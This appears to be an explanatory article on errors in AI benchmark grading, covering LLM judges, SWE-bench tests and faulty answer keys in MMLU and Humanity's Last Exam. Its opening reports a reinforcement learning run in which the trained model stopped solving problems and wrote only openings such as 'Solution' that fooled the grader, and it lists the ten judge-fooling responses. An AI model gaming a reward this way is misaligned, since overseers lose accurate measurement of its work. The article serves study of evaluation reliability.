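Tests of graders normally use responses that attempt the question, but a grader can also accept responses that don't. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this failure when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was grading each response by comparing it with an answer key. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only short openings, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the grader kept accepting them.

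The researchers then tested ten responses that contain no answer, so any acceptance by a grader was a false positive. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and the others were the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". They gave each grader every question from five test sets, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning, together with the answer key and one of the ten responses.

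| Grader | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained grader) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained grader) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the repaired grader) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

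The paper's abstract mentions rates as high as 80%, but the full results reach 95%. Claude Sonnet 4's worst result came from a blank space on MATH, and GPT-4o's came from "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K.

An ordinary check against human marks would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the majority verdict of five people at a κ of 0.88, and GPT-4o at 0.90. The damage to a benchmark run is probably small, because models seldom reply with just a colon. But a program may record blank responses when requests fail or a model runs out of tokens, and it should reject them before grading. The failure is much more serious in training, as the collapsed run showed.

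Larger graders did not always have lower false positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low rates and good agreement on normal responses, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues also had the graders reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

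Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps, when the prompt included the question, the model solved the problem itself, found that its result matched the key and answered yes. But on one of the general reasoning sets, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many answers also make sense only alongside the question, so it can't always be removed.

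The researchers' main fix was to train a grader on examples of the failure. They started with 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. A typical fragment only restates what the problem asks for. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments.

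The resulting grader, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost none of the ten responses and agreed with human marks on normal responses (κ = 0.90). But most of the improvement came from the original training data. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average false positive rate of 12.6%. Training it on the original data alone produced Multi-sub RM, with a rate of 1.1%, and including the added fragments produced Master-RM-7B, with a rate of 0.1%. Training a model to grade does not always prevent false positives, since General-Verifier, which was also trained to grade, accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of AIME problems.

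The repair targets empty openings, and the researchers did not test phrases that usually come near the end of a solution, such as a statement that the model has checked its work. The general-purpose models in the table date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to fool.

### Questions that the grader cannot answer

Some benchmarks have no answer key, or only one that a model wrote. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well graders do in these cases. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, after correcting their keys. Six models answered all 200 questions. Experts gave each of the 1,200 responses three separate marks, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers set aside the 14%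 of cases without a clear majority.

Five of the six models then acted as graders. Because they had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions that each grader had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives agreement with the experts, as Cohen's κ:

| Grader | Answered correctly: no key | Answered correctly: expert key | Answered wrongly: no key | Answered wrongly: expert key |
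|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without an answer key, the graders did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly, and agreement was only moderate on those they had answered correctly. An expert-written key helped every grader on both groups of questions, but most on the ones the grader had answered wrongly. Some of these figures are imprecise (GPT-4o's 0.16 has a margin of 0.14 either way), but the pattern is the same for all five models. Grading without a key is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions.

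With the expert key, Qwen2.5 7B agreed with the experts better overall (κ = 0.63) than GPT-4o did without it (κ = 0.47). A key written by the grader itself did not work as a replacement. When GPT-4o used its own key to grade questions it had answered wrongly, its κ was 0.13. Graders also accepted their own wrong responses more often than other models' wrong responses, and an expert key narrowed this gap.

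The key's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the five graders together reached a κ of 0.69 with expert-written keys and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had checked. They reached 0.46 without a key and 0.21 with a deliberately falsified one. Experts can therefore save effort by checking model-written keys instead of writing new ones, but using an unchecked key may be worse than using no key.

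### When the grader overrules the key

With the falsified keys, most errors were rejections of correct responses that did not match the key. But GPT-4o sometimes did not follow the key. In one key, Krumdick and colleagues had swapped the descriptions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two ways Americans save for retirement. Although they told GPT-4o in the prompt that the key was always correct, it pointed out the mistake and accepted a response that contradicted the key.

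Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied this behaviour in 13 graders. They took questions from four sets of factual questions and replaced each key with a wrong one. They also prepared one response to match the original key and another to match the replacement. A grader that followed its instructions would accept whichever response matched the key in its prompt. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

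| Grader | Random replacement: accuracy with original key → with replacement | Plausible replacement: accuracy with original key → with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

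Grading by coin toss would give 50% accuracy. The graders lost the most accuracy on responses that matched the replacement key, often rejecting them even though the match was obvious.

Further tests suggested that the drop came from a conflict between the replacement answers and what the models had learned in training. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the grader had given. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Firmer instructions to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2.

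Plausible replacements are a better guide to real mistakes than random ones, which are often absurd in a way that few real benchmark keys are. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points, depending on the dataset. GPT-5, released in August 2025, lost no more than 2.8 points in any test in the main comparison. The problem therefore depends heavily on the grader, but using a larger model does not always help, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones.

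If a grader overrules a wrong key, the item's mark may be correct, but nobody learns that the key is wrong because the stored verdict is just a 1 or a 0. The benchmark score then measures neither agreement with the key nor the true share of correct answers, and another grader that always follows the key will give a different score.

A grader can also reject a correct answer key. In the entropy question from MMLU-Pro, the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose, so the total change is 0. The usual formula, applied to the gas alone, gives about 2.9 J/K, which is what Google's Gemma 3 27B answered without answer options. A grader that solved the problem the same way could mark 2.9 as correct despite the key, which would favour models that make the same mistake.

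This second kind of error is probably less common. The graders in *No Free Labels* mostly followed expert keys on questions they had answered wrongly. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the key with a grader's own wrong answer. The grader marked about as accurately with the original key as with the replacement. The risk is greatest for widespread misconceptions, where a model has firmly learned the wrong answer. Developers could make both kinds of overruling visible by asking the grader to flag possible errors in the key separately from its verdict, as models that audit answer keys do.

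### Correcting a score for grader errors

If a developer knows a grader's false positive rate FP and false negative rate FN, simple algebra can remove the average effect of its mistakes from the score. Collecting the terms in the true accuracy p turns the earlier identity, observed = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP, into:

observed = FP + p(1 − FN − FP)

Subtracting FP and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

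p = (observed − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Suppose a grader accepts 86% of a model's answers and both error rates are 5%. Then p = (0.86 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90, so the model's accuracy is 90%, four points above its score. The formula works only if the two error rates add up to less than one, and it becomes unstable as their sum approaches one. If it gives an accuracy below zero or above 100%, the error rates may be wrong for that model, although chance can also produce such a result in a small sample.

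People have to mark a sample of answers from the model under test to estimate these rates, because rates from another model may not apply. Graders can be more lenient towards their own answers, and in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, the same graders underestimated one model and overestimated the other. In the example above, suppose the 5% false negative rate came from a different model and the true rate for this one is 10%. The model's real accuracy is then 0.81 / 0.85, or about 0.95, so the corrected score of 0.90 is still about five points too low.

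The estimated rates add uncertainty of their own. Suppose the benchmark has n items, and people have marked a separate sample in which m₁ answers are correct and m₀ are wrong. The usual approximation for the variance of the corrected score is:

variance ≈ [observed(1 − observed)/n + p²FN(1 − FN)/m₁ + (1 − p)²FP(1 − FP)/m₀] / (1 − FN − FP)²

The first term comes from the limited number of benchmark items, and the other two come from the limited number of human marks. Uncertainty about false negatives matters more when accuracy is high, and uncertainty about false positives matters more when it is low.

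For example, people might mark a random sample of 200 answers from a benchmark of 1,000 items. If they find 180 correct answers, of which the grader rejected 9, and 20 wrong ones, of which it accepted 1, both error rates are 5%. The three terms in the brackets are about 0.000120, 0.000214 and 0.000024, and the variance is about 0.00044. This gives a 95% interval of 90% ± 4.1 points, or roughly 86% to 94%. An interval that ignored grader errors would run from about 84% to 88%, which is half as wide and excludes the corrected score of 90%. Adding benchmark items would narrow the corrected interval only a little. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would be 3.4 points, because the error rates would still be estimated from 200 answers.

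Those 200 human marks are also a direct estimate of the model's accuracy: 180 out of 200 is 90%, with a margin of 4.2 points. The grader's 1,000 verdicts, corrected in this way, have therefore added almost nothing. A better method is to ask how often the grader's verdicts were right. In the sample, 171 of the 172 accepted answers were correct, as were 9 of the 28 rejected ones. Weighting these shares by the grader's overall rates of acceptance and rejection gives:

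0.86 × 171/172 + 0.14 × 9/28 = 0.90

The estimate is the same, but its margin is only about 3.0 points if the 200 answers are a random sample of the 1,000. The original correction is still useful when the sample's mix of right and wrong answers differs from the benchmark's, for example because the developer included more wrong answers to measure false positives.

Any mistakes in the human marks affect the results of either method. If the markers only compare answers with the key, as they did in the study by Chandak and colleagues, the result estimates how often the model agrees with the key. It can estimate how often the model is correct only if the markers are allowed to decide that the key is wrong.

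## Program tests as graders

Two programs can behave identically without sharing a line of code, so comparing the text of a model's program with a stored solution would reject many correct answers. Coding benchmarks therefore run the program against tests. But tests check only part of a program's behaviour, and depending on which part they check, they can reject correct programs (false negatives) or accept incorrect ones (false positives).

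### How SWE-bench marks a code change

SWE-bench takes its items from the history of open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a post called an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code once they are satisfied. Each SWE-bench item pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request contains the human-written repair, called the gold patch, and the tests for it.

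The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. It edits the files, and these edits are its own patch. It sees neither the gold patch nor the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two groups of tests that decide the mark:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that a patch resolves the issue.
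- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They are regression tests, which check that a patch has not broken something else.

Because a patch has to pass every test in both groups, one unreasonable test is enough to fail a correct patch.

The gold patch always passes. Other correct patches may not, because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every solution that someone might write from the issue alone. There are three main faults:

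| Fault | What the tests do | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | Demand a detail of the code that the task doesn't state | False negative |
| Too wide | Check a function that the task doesn't request | False negative |
| Low coverage | Miss part of what the task requests | False positive |

The original SWE-bench had many tests that were too strict. In one item, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with specific wording, including two version numbers, that they had agreed on in the pull request. The model cannot see the pull request, and it would fail the test if it made the setting work instead.

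OpenAI hired 93 software developers in 2024 to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's 2,294 items. Three developers rated each item, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. They flagged 61.1% of the items for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the items and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy items, which may explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which is consistent with many of the discarded items having been close to impossible.

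In this screening, the developers rated the risk that the tests would reject valid solutions, but they had no such scale for tests that accept invalid ones and could report those only in a free-text comment. SWE-bench Verified therefore started with better protection against false negatives than against false positives.

### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified found

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 and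 too broad in 18.8%, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its pyreverse component draws diagrams of a program's structure. The reported issue is that pyreverse ignores type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. If the code says `a: str = None`, the diagram should show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue's text. A model could put the same logic in an existing function, or call its function `read_type_hint`, and pyreverse would draw the right diagram. But Python would stop with an import error before running any tests in that file, and the patch would fail.

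The example of tests that are too wide comes from SymPy, the mathematics library that Math-Verify uses. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for solutions of

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue says that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. With a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both a and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0, so 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. A small extra check would fix this. The original pull request, however, resolved two other issues as well and extended the function to composite moduli, where p is not a prime number. The model gets only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

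The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems. OpenAI chose these problems, which are 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, because a strong model had trouble with them. The audit found about 82 flawed problems (0.594 × 138), or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed problems between 5% and 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The true number may be higher than 82, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Few of those can have tests that reject nearly every correct patch, since o3 solved them consistently, but they could well have low-coverage tests. The audit sampled problems that a model fails, so it would miss any that models pass easily because the tests are weak, and it provides little evidence about false positives.

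If the 82 flawed problems were all impossible, the highest attainable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Models had reached 80.9% by February 2026. To score above about 84%, a model would have to pass some problems whose tests check for things the issue doesn't mention. It might guess these requirements from the project's conventions, which takes some skill, or it might remember the gold patch from its training data, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

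The limit is approximate, because OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may occasionally pass one by luck. A score below the limit does not rule out memorisation either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI, its developer, had judged almost impossible, which would be worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination.

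### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the gold patches change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale tried to prevent the mismatch between issues and tests by having people rewrite each issue as a problem statement with a list of requirements and, where necessary, specify the names that the tests would look for. They also checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

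The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests were too lenient. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still required one could pass. The audit also found lists of requirements that went far beyond what the tests checked, so a model had to read many details of the gold patch that didn't affect its score.

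In another task, the tests were wrong. The program flipt has an operator that should return true if a value is not in a list. The value 3 is not in the list [5, 3.14159, 4], but the test expects false because the developers had made a mistake that they corrected later. As with a wrong answer key, a correct patch fails this test and an incorrect one passes.

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter processed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and examined the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task.

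| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with low coverage as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI based its overall estimate of about 30% on these counts. Besides the three faults described above, the company found misleading prompts, which point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. The audit renamed tests that are too wide "underspecified prompts". Both terms refer to the same mismatch, which a benchmark's makers can repair by removing the extra test or adding the missing request to the prompt.

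Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would add to the total. The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. This difference affects how to interpret the scores, because low coverage makes them too high, while the other faults usually make them too low. The agents may have missed some cases because missing tests are harder to notice. An over-strict test shows up when a good patch fails, but to find a missing test, a reviewer has to work out what the tests should have checked.

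The top score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with these findings. Low-coverage tests don't stop a correct patch from passing. Without the tasks flagged for such tests, broken tasks make up about 23% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 25% by the engineers'. If all of these were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 77%. The top-scoring model must have passed at least 25 to 35 of them. Either some of the tasks are less broken than the reviewers thought, or the model guessed or remembered what the tests required.

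In May 2026, Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, published another audit, which measured the errors directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations on them, three times each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

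Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, 30 tasks is a small sample, and the judge could make mistakes of its own. Still, the rates are high enough to matter. With a false positive rate of 0.085 and a false negative rate of 0.24, SWE-bench Pro would understate the ability of any model with a true accuracy above 26%, and a perfect model would score only 76%. Applying the usual correction to the top score gives

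p = (0.803 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.24 − 0.085) = 1.06

or 106%, which is impossible. Datacurve's average rates therefore can't be right for the model that scored 80.3%. Its false negative rate, at least, must have been lower, which is what one would expect of a model that was unusually good at anticipating the tests, whether by skill or from memory.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. The announcement coincided with the release of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, so it would help if outsiders could check its judgments, but it did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

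The benchmarks' makers have said little in public. In October 2026, Scale's page for SWE-bench Pro still described its checks on the tests without mentioning either company's audit. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported the problem to the project and got no reply. In June 2026, SWE-bench, the project behind the original benchmark, still offered SWE-bench Verified for "reliable evaluation".

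### Wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false positives among 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests, all from the top 30 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They used GPT-5 to write stricter tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for the issue, including tests for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run. It then wrote subtly faulty versions of the gold patch that still passed the official tests, and added a test to catch any version that the new tests also missed.

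The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but not the exceptions. By the new tests' standard, only about 80% of the patches that SWE-bench accepted were correct, compared with more than 99% of the answers accepted by the rule-based mathematics graders that Huang and colleagues tested.

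But a stricter test can also introduce false negatives. One item asks for a change to how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The official test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail when the new test supplies a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, and they would crash if someone had stored a password as a number. But the issue arguably never asked for numerical passwords to be supported, in which case the new test is too broad.

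Yu and colleagues checked the new tests for all 500 items and found 53 items with tests too closely tied to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. If those 53 items were excluded, the new tests would still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

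SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), began by running all the available test files on patches from three systems. The projects' own developers wrote these tests, which makes them harder to dismiss as unfair. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified failed, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

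They also had a language model write tests that pass with the gold patch and fail with the model's patch, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, because the issue may allow more than one behaviour. The researchers examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect and that this inflated the scores by about six points.

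One of the wrong patches was for the SymPy library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) caused an error about imaginary coordinates, although both numbers are real. The check for imaginary numbers handled unevaluated expressions incorrectly. The model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and the official tests passed, but SymPy would then also accept coordinates that really were imaginary.

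The software's maintainers apply a higher standard than either set of tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI models without telling them who had written the patches. They also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted only 68% of these, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

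Only some of the rejected patches were false positives in the ordinary sense, so the false positive rate is not 50%. In those cases, the maintainers found that the patch didn't fix the problem or that it broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench does not claim to test. The models also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human developers usually do.

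METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one of the issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding of 82 flawed problems, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged patches that models had written, and a strict test doesn't affect a model's score if its patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. As models improve, a growing share of the patches that fail will be correct ones that strict tests rejected.

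## Wrong, ambiguous and outdated answer keys

The tests for one SWE-bench Pro task expect the wrong result because a developer of the flipt program made a mistake. Answer keys to ordinary questions contain similar mistakes, and better grading doesn't remove them.

Some keys are simply wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, presented a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes the next token, and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question asks how often the target should accept if the same model does both jobs. The chance of acceptance is

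r = min(1, P(target) / P(draft))

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the proposed token. Identical models give identical probabilities, so r is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, corrected it to 1.

Other questions are ambiguous or leave out information needed to answer them. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found many of these in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Many law questions assume US law without specifying it. The key may be correct under one reading, and a model gets the mark if its answer happens to follow that reading.

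A clear question can also have several defensible answers. The key for one logic question in MMLU accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, although both mean "F and L and not C". Sometimes the evidence conflicts. For a question about how much corruption Ethiopians saw in their political parties in 2013, one data source supports the key and another contradicts it.

Finally, a key can be right at first and become wrong later. Astronomers knew of 82 moons of Saturn in 2020 and 274 by March 2025. A benchmark that still has 82 as its key will mark 274 wrong.

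A competent model loses the mark every time the key is wrong, but only about half the time when two options are equally good and the key accepts just one. When the key is outdated, models with current knowledge lose marks that models with equally outdated knowledge get.

### The highest score a perfect model can get

Suppose that a share w of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that each question has only one right answer. A model that always answers correctly will then score 1 − w. A model with true accuracy p will score about

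score = p(1 − w)

if it is equally accurate on the questions with wrong keys and its own mistakes never match them. The table shows what happens when 5% of the keys are wrong:

| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |

The wrong keys matter little for the weakest model, but most of the strongest model's apparent mistakes are correct answers. A developer who studies them to find the model's weaknesses will mainly find faults in the benchmark.

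Wrong keys also hide progress when models are already highly accurate. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy has halved its errors, but its score rises only from 93.1% to 94.05%. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this improvement could easily be mistaken for chance.

A model can exceed the limit of 1 − w by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or by having memorized the key from its training data. Ambiguous questions lower the limit by less than their share of the benchmark, because a competent model will match some of their keys.

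### What the 57% figure for MMLU means

University students assembled MMLU from free online sources. To create MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. The experts asked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether any option was correct, whether more than one was, and whether the key matched the correct option. They also looked for each question's original source where they could.

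Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions examined. About 30% had a wrong key, about 15% were unclear and 4% had more than one correct answer. One key listed sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

Many of the virology questions with wrong keys were easy, such as one that required choosing the description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect that the keys went wrong when someone copied the questions from a textbook. College chemistry has clear signs of such copying errors. Where a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. These mistakes have little to do with difficulty, and careful proofreading could have caught most of them.

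The 57% is far above the rate for the benchmark as a whole. More than 20% of the questions in college chemistry and logical fallacies had faults, as did more than 9% of the whole sample. The sample gave every subject equal weight, but MMLU has many more questions on some subjects than on others. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty. If a perfect model lost the mark on every faulty question, it would score about 93.5%. The true maximum is somewhat higher, because the 6.49% includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers, and a perfect model could still get the mark on some of these.

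Experts don't always agree about what counts as a fault. When three annotators judged whether the same questions contained a fault, they agreed perfectly in formal logic (κ = 1.0) and almost perfectly in chemistry (0.95), but less in virology (0.67). Even people who know the subject would probably disagree about some of the virology questions.

Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the original virology questions, but between 86% and 93% once the faulty questions were left out. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among the ten to joint first. However, only 43 questions remained, so each was worth 2.3 percentage points, and a single question separated the models in joint first place from those in joint fifth. The new scores are therefore much better evidence of the models' overall knowledge of virology than of their ranking.

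Some other score changes in the study can't be due to faulty questions. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when the researchers counted only the sound questions. If both scores came from the same set of answers, at least 84% of the questions would have to be faulty, and far fewer were. The scores come from separate evaluations, which must have differed in some other way.

In professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty keys. This is possible, but a model can also match the key by choosing the intended reading of an unclear question, or by luck when two options are correct and the key lists only one. Only matches with plainly wrong keys would be good evidence of memorisation.

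### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, many of them at the level of advanced research. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Reviewers did not have to fully check a question's explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. After releasing the benchmark, the makers used a crowd-sourced bug bounty to find remaining errors.

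FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after finding many of them puzzling. One of its agents searched the literature, and human experts gave their own judgments. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions. FutureHouse concluded that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research, according to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025). The audit found support for about half of the answers, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

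One question is how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The listed answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that staff must use an opened ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. The mistake may come from a misleading slide in a presentation on the website of California's pharmacy regulator. AI research tools often find the same slide and repeat its answer, which the benchmark scores as correct.

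Another question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key says oganesson, but laboratories have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases. Some of FutureHouse's other objections are less decisive. For example, it rejected the claim that adult snakeflies eat nectar because it could find no record of this, but an obscure record might exist. Even then, the question would break the benchmark's rule that each question should have one objectively correct answer.

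The makers responded with a new expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers, which the makers called normal for a benchmark at this level. They said the figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a standard they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as faulty.

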